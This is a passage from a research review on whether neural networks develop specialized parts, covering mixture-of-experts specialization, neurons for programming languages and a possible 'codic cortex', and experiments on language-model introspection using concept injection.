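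The subsets also corresponded to recognizable subjects. Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens by which experts they used. The standard model's groups included prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's included health, news reporting, US politics, and film and book reviews. The standard model also balanced its load over the whole batch, which removed the pressure against specialization, but this was not enough to organize its experts by subject.

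The researchers also tried training a standard model on a trillion tokens and adding the pools only for a final 50 billion. The table gives percent accuracy on MMLU.

| Experts kept per layer | Pools throughout training | Pools only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

Using pools throughout training worked better, but adding them for about the last 5% still made small subsets of experts far more useful than those of the standard model. The organization of the experts was evidently not yet fixed when the pools were added.

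EMO's subsets still don't meet this report's definition of a module. As with Shi and colleagues' sub-networks, keeping a subset shows that it can work nearly alone, but not that removing it would do selective damage. However, on a category of exam questions with no common subject, small subsets of EMO did worse than small models trained from scratch, which suggests that abilities are concentrated. The researchers left this category out of their averages for both models.

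### Experts with assigned roles

In EMO, the subjects emerge from the data, but in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) chose the roles themselves, modelling them on four networks in the human brain: language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. They made four copies of every layer in small pretrained language models, including the attention heads, and a router sent each token to one of the four copies. The copies were identical at first, so dividing the layers this way did not give any of them a role.

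Training assigned the roles in three stages:

1. The researchers trained the copies on 3,055 worked examples. Another AI model had labelled each sentence with one of the four roles, and each copy learned only from the sentences with its own label.
2. They froze the copies and trained the router on the same examples, so that it learned where to send each kind of text.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples with no role labels.

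The experts largely kept their roles through the third stage, although it had about 300 times as many examples as the first two. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced performance on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. Removing the language expert reduced performance on every test. The models performed as well as or better than comparable models without assigned roles, so specialization did not require a loss of ability.

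Specialization depended partly on the design. When AlKhamissi and colleagues copied only the feed-forward blocks and let the experts share attention, as most mixtures of experts do, clear specialization did not appear at some model sizes. The tests they had earlier used to look for brain-like networks in ordinary language models also gave mixed results here. The reasoning test identified the logic expert, but the test for understanding other minds was less successful at identifying the social expert.

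### Groups of neurons that compete

A third approach needs neither document boundaries nor assigned roles. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer of an ordinary image classifier into groups of neurons. For each image, the most active group stays on and the network silences the others, so no separate router is necessary. The researchers added a loss with two parts:

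added loss = average entropy for each image − entropy of average use

Entropy measures how evenly probabilities are spread over the groups. The first part of the added loss is low when each image clearly activates one group. The second part rewards even use of the groups across a batch of images, which prevents the same group from being activated every time. The batch mixes many classes, so a group can specialize in dogs without making overall use uneven. The added loss never uses class labels, although the network's main loss does.

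With four groups, which group won depended far more on an image's class than in an ordinary network. The mutual information between group and class, which is 0 when the two are independent and at most 1.39 with four groups, rose from 0.04 to 0.65. Accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 57.8%. Related classes, such as different breeds of dog, went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. The researchers also tried Golechha and colleagues' approach, a loss that rewards separate clusters of weights, but it raised the mutual information only to 0.05.

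Groups must run alone during training to work well alone afterwards. When the researchers kept the added loss but left all the groups on during training, the groups still came to favour different classes. But accuracy fell when only the winning group stayed on at test time, because each group had learned to rely on the others.

The ablations show less specialization than the mutual information suggests. The researchers matched each class to the group it activated most, then removed one group at a time. In the layer discussed above, accuracy fell by 11.0 points more on a group's own classes than on other classes. In an ordinary network divided into the same number of groups, the difference was 10.6 points. The next layer was the only one where the difference was clearly larger with competition, at 18.2 points compared with 6.8 without it. Competition therefore changed which groups responded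 to which classes much more reliably than it made the damage selective. The main experiments used small image networks, so it is unclear how well the method would work in a language model.

### Pressure and architecture

EMO provides the clearest evidence that dividing a network into parts does not determine what the parts do. EMO and the standard model have the same experts, the same kind of router and the same training text. They differ only in the training rule, yet one model's experts grouped by subject and the other's by type of word. Béna and Goodman's tiny networks had already suggested that separate connections alone produce little specialization, and the same is true of separate experts in much larger models.

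Architecture still limits which training pressures engineers can apply. They can restrict which experts a document uses only if the network has experts, and the brain-inspired roles were more reliable when each expert had its own attention heads. In Rossigneux and Haroun's network, competition in the first of three layers reduced accuracy more than competition in later layers, probably because every class needed the first layer's features. Division is most useful where it doesn't lose features that many tasks share.

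The training pressures that produced specialized parts also contained information about what belongs together. EMO's rule treats each document as a unit, so a model trained on documents that all mixed law with mathematics might develop a single pool for both. The brain-inspired model had labelled sentences, and the image network had class labels in its main loss. An ordinary language model gets no such instruction about its internal organization. These experiments show that engineers can easily produce specialized parts, but not that prediction alone would produce the same ones.

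## Whether AI systems develop a faculty for code

Engineers do not design any part of a standard language model specifically for programming. In 2000, when neural networks could not yet write useful programs, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed building such a part for a seed AI, an AI designed to understand and improve itself. Language models have since learned to program without engineers building one, though training may have produced something like it.

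### The codic cortex

Yudkowsky's *What is a codic cortex?* (2000) describes a part of an AI that would perceive programs as the visual cortex perceives scenes. Vision begins with simple features such as edges and builds up to shapes and objects. A codic cortex would likewise begin with small features of a program, such as a line that follows a pointer (the address of a piece of data) without checking that it points to anything, and build up to large ones, such as whether the program consists of separable parts.

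A codic cortex could detect features of a program, such as modularity, without treating them as goals, just as a person sees that a knife has a sharp edge before thinking about what to cut with it. The cortex would only detect such features. The AI would write programs later, once it had formed concepts about code and could imagine a program that fitted them.

A person studying a program that plays tic-tac-toe works out what each line does, then reasons towards what the whole program does. Unless the program is very short, they lose track of the connections and end up thinking about what the code should do instead of the code itself. An AI with a codic cortex would perceive all the code and its features at once, up to the limits of its working memory. Yudkowsky suggested that one way to build up this perception was to run each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand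 random ones.

A sensory modality has to belong to a larger system that forms concepts from what it perceives. By this standard a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, is not a codic cortex, although it detects some of the same features. Neither the chess computer Deep Blue nor Garry Kasparov, the champion it defeated, had a sensory modality for chess. Kasparov had an ordinary visual cortex and very powerful concepts about chess, so world-class skill in a domain doesn't require a faculty for it.

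### The Fibonacci test

By 2002 Yudkowsky was calling the proposal a sensory modality for code. His test case was a pair of programs that compute the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). The recursive program finds a number by calling itself to find the two before it, while the iterative program starts at the beginning and repeatedly adds the last two numbers. An AI with a good modality should perceive the two programs as the same piece of code, just as people who tilt their heads still see the same chess pawn, even though the light reaching each receptor in the eye may have changed.

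On this view, the purpose of a sense is to pick out what stays the same. Natural light varies in three main ways, and people have three kinds of colour receptor, just enough to correct for the light and see a surface as the same colour at noon and at sunset. A sense for code would correct for differences such as variable names and the choice between a loop and recursion.

The two Fibonacci programs compute the same function with different algorithms. To find the 30th number, the simplest recursive program makes about 1.7 million calls, while the iterative one does 28 additions. A useful modality would have to detect this difference too, as vision detects that the pawn is tilted.

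One objection is that senses work by discarding detail, but in code almost any detail can matter. One patch of a wall is much like another, but changing "<" to "≤" can make a loop run one time too many and create a security flaw. It is also mathematically impossible to write a procedure that decides, for every pair of programs, whether they do the same thing.

The impossibility result is not a serious problem. Yudkowsky pointed out that vision fails on most possible images, which look like random noise, and argued that a modality that worked equally well on every possible program would probably be extracting the wrong information. People write most programs for other people to understand, so real code has regularities that a modality could use. The objection about detail is stronger, because a modality could give a quick impression of what a program does, but the AI would still have to check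 the details by reasoning, and an attacker could write code that gives a false impression, as an optical illusion does.

Yudkowsky predicted that a mind with relatively primitive general intelligence might program better than people do if it had a sensory modality for code. People have been programming for less than a century, far too short a time for natural selection to build a complex faculty for it, so they have to rely on abstract reasoning and tools such as compilers. He took the fragility of ordinary software as a sign of how poorly this works.

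### Programmers' brains

People could still acquire a faculty for code by learning. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, yet skilled readers have a patch of visual cortex that responds strongly to written words. In 2020, two teams used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to find which brain regions programmers use to understand code.

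In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) scanned 24 people who knew Python and 19 who knew ScratchJr, a language for young children that uses pictures instead of text. Participants predicted the result of either a short program or the same steps described in English, so any difference in brain activity should come from reading code rather than from, say, doing the arithmetic.

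In each participant, a difficult memory task located the multiple-demand network, and the usual comparison of sentences with made-up words located the language network. The results were:

- The multiple-demand network responded more strongly to code than to the English versions, in both programming languages and both halves of the brain.
- The language network responded more weakly to code than to the English versions. For ScratchJr, its response was no stronger than for made-up words.
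- Replacing the English variable names in Python with Japanese ones made no difference to the language network, even in people who knew no Japanese.
- Outside areas that process vision, every region that responded to code also responded to the memory task.

Ivanova and colleagues found no region specialized for code. They note that their participants might not have had enough practice to develop one; those in the Python group had about six years' experience on average. Specialized neurons could also be too finely mixed with others for fMRI to detect.

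Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, studied 15 programmers with an average of 11 years' experience. They compared participants' brain activity when judging what real Python functions would output and when memorizing scrambled ones. Real code produced more activity, and greater difficulty can't explain this because participants answered more slowly on the scrambled code.

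The regions that responded to real code overlapped most with those for formal logic. They overlapped less with regions for mathematics, language and a simple task that required ignoring distractions. These three overlaps did not differ significantly. General effort therefore seems to explain less of the activity than logic does. Activity patterns in these regions also indicated whether a function used a loop or an "if" statement, with 65% to 68% accuracy (chance was 50%).

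Liu and colleagues found that code mainly engages the left side of the brain, but Ivanova and colleagues disagree. They plausibly attribute the difference to the comparison of real with scrambled code, which combines reading a program with carrying out its steps. In their Python experiment, carrying out the steps mainly engaged the left side, while reading engaged both sides.

Expertise seems to change how the brain represents code. *Expert Programmers Have Fine-Tuned Cortical Representations of Source Code* reports that the better programmers were at categorizing programs, the more accurately researchers could identify a program's category from their brain activity. These patterns of activity were spread across the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes, so practice appears to refine existing systems rather than create a new region for code.

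### Neurons for one programming language

Language models are easier to study at this level of detail because researchers can remove individual neurons. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) looked for neurons specific to one of five programming languages in Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a code model. To score a neuron for a language, they multiplied its activity by the slope of the loss with respect to that activity, took the absolute value, and averaged the results over programs in that language. A neuron counted as specific to a language if its score there was among the highest in the model and at least 1.5 times its score for any other language.

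The researchers then set these neurons to zero and asked Llama to solve programming problems, with three attempts at each. The table shows the percentage it solved.

| Language | Neurons removed | Normal score | Without these neurons | Without as many random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,290 | 47.6 | 6.7 | 31.1 |
| Java | 1,008 | 49.4 | 27.4 | 51.2 |
| Python | 4,656 | 46.3 | 7.9 | 37.8 |
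| Go | 315 | 34.8 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.9 | 23.2 | 40.2 |

Go and Java showed a clean double dissociation. Removing the Go neurons left the Java score at 49.4%, and removing the Java neurons left the Go score at 35.3%. Other languages were harder to separate. Removing Llama's Python neurons cut its JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%, although removing Qwen's barely affected its JavaScript score.

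In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons specific to each of 11 programming languages and English. They selected neurons by how often they were active in each language, then measured how much worse the model predicted text without them. In Llama-3.1-8B they found specific neurons for most languages, but C# and Java were hard to separate from the rest. In CodeLlama 7B, whose later training was mostly on code, English was the only language for which removing the selected neurons clearly harmed predictions in that language more than in others.

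Selecting neurons by activity alone can be misleading. When Yin and colleagues selected neurons this way in Llama, removing the "JavaScript neurons" raised the model's JavaScript score from 40.9% to 47.1%. The CodeLlama result still hints that heavy training on code leads programming languages to share neurons with one another while English keeps some of its own. A general faculty for code would produce that pattern, but so would a model that simply used its English neurons for ordinary prose.

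### Neurons for every programming language

A better candidate for a faculty is the set of 12,087 neurons in Llama, less than 1% of the total, that Yin and colleagues found to be important in all five languages. Without them, the model solved no problems in any language. Removing the same number of random neurons also did severe damage, but the model still solved 8% to 21% of the problems, depending on the language. Removing a similar set from Qwen also reduced its scores to zero.

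However, these experiments show only that the neurons are necessary for code, not that they are specialized for it. The only test was whether the models could write working programs, and a model that had lost the ability to follow instructions, or to produce coherent text at all, would also have scored zero. Some neurons stay highly active on almost any task, as described earlier, and they could easily be in this set.

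### Representations of what a program does

Like the Fibonacci test, comparing a model's representations of different programs can help show what it treats as the same. Yin and colleagues replaced the variable names in programs with random strings and compared the model's average activity on each program before and after. They also compared versions of the same program in different languages. The representations were at or near their most similar in the middle layers, roughly layers 8 to 15 of Llama's 32. In about the same layers, a simple classifier had the most trouble identifying each token's grammatical role, such as whether it belonged to a loop.

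Yin and colleagues use the term "concept layers" for layers where the model represents what a program does more than how it is written. Later layers recover the grammatical detail the model needs to write code. The concept layers resemble what Yudkowsky wanted from a modality, since their representation of a program changes little when its surface form changes.

A high similarity score means little by itself, because two unrelated programs might also have similar representations. Kargaran and colleagues used a stricter test, which a pair of matching programs passed only if their representations were more similar to each other than to those of any program that did something else. Just before the final layer, about 90% of the pairs passed on average. But the matching programs had the same structure and even the same variable names, so a model could have matched many of them without representing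 what they did.

Translating a program into another language usually preserves its algorithm, so neither comparison is the Fibonacci test. Yin and colleagues came closer when they used the concept layers to detect code clones, which are programs that do the same thing despite differences in their text. They report that this was effective without further training. The experiment shows that the layers contain information about a program's function, but not that the model uses it.

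The middle layers may also represent more than code. Kargaran and colleagues asked models to translate programs and converted the activity in each layer directly into its most likely next words. When CodeLlama was partway through translating a loop from Java to Rust, its activity corresponded to words such as "range" and "until", which are not keywords in either language but occur in English and in other programming languages. This suggests that the model represents the idea of a range in a form shared with ordinary English. But the method can only produce words from the model's vocabulary, so even a concept specific to code would appear as some familiar word.

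### A faculty, a vocabulary or formal reasoning

The neurons for individual languages look more like a vocabulary than a faculty. The programming problems were the same in every language, so a model that can still solve them in Java after losing its Go neurons has kept the ability to solve them but lost the ability to express the solutions in Go. Kargaran and colleagues found that neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the last three layers, where the model selects its next token. This is what the library model would predict, because in that model the knowledge about each language is separate and the procedures for using it are shared.

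The shared procedures may not be specific to code either. Han and colleagues found that programming tasks used many of the same neurons as arithmetic and logic, and Liu and colleagues found that in people, programming overlapped most with logic. Following a program and checking a proof both require keeping track of values and applying rules in order. The experts for code in Command A+ were also not cleanly separable from those for other skills.

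The evidence so far best fits the view that models handle code with a broader system for formal reasoning, combined with separate knowledge of each programming language. This view explains why models can lose one language and keep another, and why both brains and models process code similarly to logic. But some of the neurons that all programming languages share could still be needed only for code. Experiments that test only code, or that group code with logic from the start, would not identify them.

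### The prediction and present ability

Current models program much better than one would expect if programming required a purpose-built faculty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured this for the evaluation organization METR using time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

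The figures depend on how long people take to complete the tasks, which is hard to measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions behind the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The time horizons themselves were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size wouldn't change the conclusion that models program very well.

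Models are weaker at tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Programming ability has run ahead of some other abilities, which is roughly what Yudkowsky's prediction implies. A simpler explanation is that a computer can check automatically whether a program passes its tests, so developers can use reinforcement learning to improve programming far more easily than they can improve judgement. Mathematics has improved for the same reason, and explaining that improvement doesn't require supposing that models have a separate modality for mathematics.

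Yudkowsky's prediction remains untested. He said that a modality for code might be enough for a mind with primitive general intelligence to exceed human programmers, but he didn't say it was necessary. The systems that now program well are a poor example of primitive general intelligence, because they learned from text on nearly every subject before developers trained them further on code. Their success shows that broad training can produce strong programming without a designed modality, but not what one would do for a much narrower system.

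Transformers also have some of what Yudkowsky wanted from a codic cortex. A transformer given a whole program processes all its tokens in parallel, layer by layer, and attention can connect distant lines directly, while a human programmer has to read the lines in order and remember them. But a transformer processes a recipe or a poem in the same way, so this advantage comes from its general design and is not evidence of a part specialized for code.

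### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test for a faculty by combining Ivanova and colleagues' matched problems with the ablations used on language models. They would first find the neurons that matter for predicting what programs do in several languages. They would then remove these neurons and give the model four kinds of task:

1. programs in an invented language, with all its keywords and rules explained in the prompt;
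2. the same problems described in English;
3. arithmetic and logic problems;
4. ordinary text with no formal reasoning.

The invented language matters because it separates understanding code from knowing the vocabulary of Python or Java. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of damage:

| What the shared neurons provide | Invented language | Same problems in English | Arithmetic and logic | Ordinary text |
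|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faculty for code | Impaired | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| Knowledge of existing programming languages | Intact | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| Formal reasoning | Impaired | Impaired | Impaired | Intact |
| General processing | Impaired | Impaired | Impaired | Impaired |

The researchers would need to remove an equal number of random neurons for comparison, since random removal did so much damage in Llama. To show a double dissociation, they would also have to find neurons whose removal harmed logic but not the invented programming language. If the shared neurons were a mixture, they could repeat the test on smaller groups, or on combinations of activity across neurons.

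A faculty for code might not be a sensory modality, so a second experiment would apply the Fibonacci test directly. Researchers could collect pairs of programs that compute the same function with different algorithms, and other pairs that differ by a single symbol but compute different functions. After replacing all the variable names, they would check whether the middle layers represent the programs in the first kind of pair as more alike than those in the second. They could also copy the middle-layer activity from one program in a pair to the other and see whether the model's predictions of the program's output change only when the functions differ.

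The model would have to answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. If it could recognize that the two Fibonacci programs were equivalent only after working through them in writing, it would be doing what Yudkowsky thought human programmers do.

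## Whether AI systems develop a faculty for modelling themselves

An AI that improves itself would need to understand its own workings as well as code. A self-model is an internal representation of a system's own states or behaviour that the system uses to predict, report or control them. When people say that an AI knows something about itself, they may mean any of four abilities:

1. Stating facts from text: a model says it is a transformer because its training taught it to say so.
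2. Predicting its own behaviour: it says how it would answer a question before answering it.
3. Detecting its own internal states: its report changes when its activity changes, although the text it has read stays the same.
4. Control: it uses information about itself to change what it does.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model can accurately describe itself as a transformer without examining its own workings. Any other system that had read the same text could state the same fact. Such ordinary knowledge gives no reason to expect a separate module, so the evidence for a self-modelling faculty has to come from the other three abilities.

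### Aisa and Aileen

Yudkowsky asked when an AI, named Aisa for the example, could legitimately use the word "I". Labelling a data item "hamburger" does not give a program knowledge of hamburgers, and labelling one "Aisa" does not give Aisa knowledge of itself. But if Aisa registers when it uses a certain heuristic (rule of thumb), learns which situations lead to its use, and predicts the results, then it has a model of something called Aisa. If Aisa also gives the heuristic more computing power where it works well, the model affects what Aisa does.

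An AI could have a model of itself without recognizing that it is the thing being modelled. Yudkowsky recalled a remark by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that the program Cyc knew that there was a thing called Cyc, and that Cyc was a computer, but not that it was Cyc. Yudkowsky answered that "I will use heuristic X" has to work differently in an AI called Aisa from the same claim about Aileen, a similar AI, because Aisa can only predict what Aileen will do but can decide what Aisa will do. This matters when the first step of a three-step plan is useless without the others, because Aisa has to treat its own later steps as things it will choose, not just as events to forecast.

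The example suggests testing for a dedicated faculty by comparing how accurately a system answers questions about itself and about similar systems. A general ability to model agents might make both sets of answers accurate, so only a difference in accuracy would point to something specific to the self.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could predict their own responses without any written reasoning. In one task, a model had to predict which word would appear at a given position among the first ten words of its response. In another, it had to predict how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them.

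Models that did well on one task did not reliably do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest scores on both of these tasks, but it was right only 42% of the time when identifying which of five similar questions had led to one of its responses, compared with 61% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A single faculty for self-prediction should have helped with all three tasks.

A model also doesn't need a separate part to have an advantage at predicting itself. Lindsey describes an argument by Song and colleagues that models are better at predicting models similar to them, and that each model is most similar to itself. A model can also start the computation that would produce its real answer and report where it is heading. In that case, the same parts would produce the behaviour and predict it.

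A model's knowledge of what it knows is a better candidate for such a faculty. In an earlier case study that Lindsey cites, the mechanism that determined whether a model knew of a person or thing appeared to be separate from the ones that retrieved facts about them. Similarly, people can recognize a name before they recall anything about its owner. The model's mechanism would be a narrow self-model, though it can work without the model inspecting its own activity.

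### Concept injection

To test whether models can detect their internal states, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, put known states into them. The experiment works as follows:

1. Record the model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for the same request about other words. The difference is a pattern that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
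3. Add the pattern at one layer while the model processes the question and answers it. The text of the question stays the same.
4. Count a success only if the model says it detects a thought before it mentions the concept, and then names the concept correctly.

The order matters because the pattern makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model might output it without having detected anything unusual. To report detecting a thought before naming it, the model needs some internal sign that its activity is unusual.

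At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect a thought. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result. In one failed trial with an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm.

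In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's response and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident, but did so less often if Lindsey had injected the matching pattern into its activity before the word appeared. Injecting the pattern afterwards had no such effect, so the model seems to compare the word with its own earlier activity.

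Injections had the most effect on whether Opus 4.1 accepted the word when they were made slightly past the middle of the model. The model detected injected thoughts best about two-thirds of the way through, where injections did not affect whether it accepted the word. Lindsey therefore thinks the simplest explanation is several narrow circuits, each supporting one kind of self-report, instead of a general mechanism that could answer any question about the model's states. The difference in layers is only indirect evidence, because it shows where an injection is effective but not which parts of the model produce the report.

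### From an injection to a report

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the parts involved in Gemma 3 27B, an open model that detected about 39% of injections. They looked at features in the activity of the feed-forward blocks and found two kinds that work in sequence:

- Gate features push the model towards answering "no". They are most active when there is no injection.
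- Evidence carriers become more active as an injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of them, each sensitive to particular kinds of injection. One that responds to geological terms, for example, reacts to an injection of "granite".

By default, the model therefore reports no injected thought, and an injection leads it to report one by weakening this default response. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They tested identification separately by starting the answer for the model, so that it only had to name the concept. Resetting the gates reduced correct answers on this test much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection and identification thus depend on largely different mechanisms, with some overlap.

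Macar and colleagues tested successive versions of another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, and found that the ability to tell injections from ordinary trials appeared after direct preference optimization. This training stage uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Before it, the model had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate example responses. That earlier version claimed to detect a thought 11.5 percentage points less often with an injection than without one. After direct preference optimization, the model claimed detection 9.8 points more often with an injection than without.

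Preference training produced the ability, even when the researchers applied it directly to the base model, which has only learned to predict text. It also worked to some extent with pairs of responses from any single subject area in the data. Further supervised training on only the preferred responses did not produce the ability. The comparison between better and worse responses seems to matter more than any content about introspection in the responses.

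Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that a base model could already report something about its internal states. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, injected a pattern into one of them and asked which one they had altered. With a strong injection at the first layer, the model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. With an injection of the same relative strength six layers later, it was right 37.7% of the time.

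The two results are compatible, because choosing among nine sentences doesn't require the model to decide whether anything happened. A base model might carry information about an injection but lack a sensible threshold for answering "yes". Preference training could supply that threshold, and the gates could be how the model implements it. This would fit the finding that the gates responded much more weakly to injections in the base version of Gemma.

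Preference training may also set the threshold for reporting an injection too high. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction of activity that leads Gemma to refuse requests, its detection rate for weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. A low detection rate can therefore result from a learned habit of denying internal states as well as from a lack of information about them.

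This circuit is probably not specialized for self-modelling. Many of the gates respond to text in or just before negative answers, which suggests they help produce "no" in general. Some evidence carriers are ordinary features for subjects like geology and astronomy, and others respond to interjections. To establish that the gates have a dedicated role, researchers would need to show that resetting them does not change answers to other yes-or-no questions.

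### Reporting whether and where

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues found a similar division among attention heads. They listed ten words, injected a pattern into one or none of them, and asked the model to give the affected word's label or answer "none". They scored only the start of the answer, so the model could not use its own writing as a clue. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters picked the right word 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice among the ten.

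A group of 32 gate heads in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of all the heads, influenced whether a model reported any position. One or two router heads in a later layer influenced which position it reported. To test this division, the researchers gave the gate heads the outputs they had produced after an injection into one word, and gave the router heads the outputs they had produced after an injection into another. The models named the router heads' word in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in only 3% to 5%. When the researchers reset the gate heads to normal, the models answered "none" more often, even if the router heads still carried a position.

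Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found no single attention head that mattered much for detection. Zou and colleagues selected their gate heads as a group, which can reveal heads that substitute for one another. Their task also requires attention, because only attention can move information from the affected word to the answer. The feed-forward gates and the attention gates could therefore belong to different circuits for different questions. Zou and colleagues add that both groups of heads affect how often a model reports a position, so their roles partly overlap.

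### Noticing without knowing what

A model may be able to name an injected concept without detecting it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named a specific wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. The wrong guesses tended to be common, pleasant words for concrete things. They should have been related to the injected concept if detecting an injection had revealed something about its content.

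Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect only that something is unusual. A correct name then comes from the injection itself, which keeps making the concept more likely as the model writes. Three further results support this:

- When the researchers put the concept word into the conversation beforehand, identification improved more than detection did.
- When they stopped the injection before the answer began, Qwen detected injections about as often, but after injections in later layers it mentioned the concept much less.
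- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answers. Correct ones appeared after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

The circuit in Gemma suggests how this could happen. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but the carriers all act on a common set of gates. The gates could then detect an anomaly without preserving which concept caused it.

Lederman and Mahowald also ran a version of the Aisa and Aileen test in which they asked an injected model whether researchers had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers, it answered "yes" about the other model as often as about itself, so an injection at those layers seems to bias answers to any question of this kind. At other layers, it answered "yes" more often about itself, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection there is real. Even at one of these layers, though, a strong injection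 led Qwen to say, 29% of the time, that it felt as though it had hands. The evidence for a distinction between self and other is therefore limited to certain layers and depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

### Odd text and odd activity

A model might detect injections with a mechanism that responds to anything unusual, including unusual text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this with prompts that told the model it was obsessed with some concept, without injecting anything. Llama 3.1 70B, which had detected real injections, also reported injected thoughts after these prompts. When it could choose between altered text, altered activity and no change, its answers were near chance. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of interference, and mostly answered that there was none.

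Singh and colleagues also examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier did about as well using only the representation of the words before the first layer, so the models' success was not clear evidence of introspection. In a second control, the researchers made the labels arbitrary, so that the meaning of the text no longer helped predict them. The models then did little better than always guessing the more common label.

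The objection about surface cues is convincing for the label experiments, but not for injections. Zou and colleagues used identical text with and without an injection, so the text could not have revealed the answer. When they instead replaced a listed word with the concept word and injected nothing, the models rarely picked it out. They also reject the contrast between introspection and detecting anomalies, arguing that detecting an anomaly in one's own activity is introspection if the report depends on that activity and doesn't simply translate it into words.

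This reply doesn't meet a further requirement set by Singh and colleagues, who reserve "introspection" for a second-order process, one that takes another of the system's computations as its input and can fail separately from it. A model that judges whether a film review is positive also reads its own activations, yet nobody would call that introspection. They think the circuit that Macar and colleagues found is a useful first step but could still be an ordinary anomaly detector.

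Rubin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the network's activity, and it was right 37% of the time even on an untrained network with random weights. An injection evidently leaves a trace that spreads through a transformer even without training. A trained model that reports the trace has learned to use it, but this doesn't require a general ability to inspect its own computation.

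Lindsey notes that models never encounter injections during training, so whatever detects them must have developed for another purpose. That purpose may be to track how well each new word fits the preceding text, which helps to predict what comes next. Such a detector would be specialized for anomalies in general, of which the model's own altered states are only one kind.

### Using a self-model

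Evidence that models can control their internal states is harder to interpret. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The pattern for aquariums in their internal activity was stronger when they were told to think about aquariums than when they were told not to. Promising the models a reward for thinking about aquariums had about the same effect as instructing them to. But Lindsey cautions that controlling the pattern may not require awareness of internal states, because the models could be using the same mechanisms they use to talk about a topic.

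*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) describes something closer to Aisa. A network disables or replaces its own parts, observes how this affects its performance, and trains a predictive model on the results. It then uses the predictions to choose changes to its structure. As the number of pairs of parts it tested rose from 4 to 56, its average error in predicting the effects of untried changes fell by more than half.

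The network also made better choices when it used its predictions. Its average shortfall from the best available choice, on a normalized scale, was 0.26, compared with 0.38 when it ignored the predictions and chose at random. However, a simpler method that relied directly on the recorded results did about as well. The self-model was built in, so the experiment shows what such a part can contribute, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

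### Networks that become easier to predict

Learning a self-model can also change the system that it models. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, photographs or film reviews while also predicting the activations of some of their own hidden units. They minimized

total loss = w₁ × classification loss + w₂ × average of (predicted activation − actual activation)²

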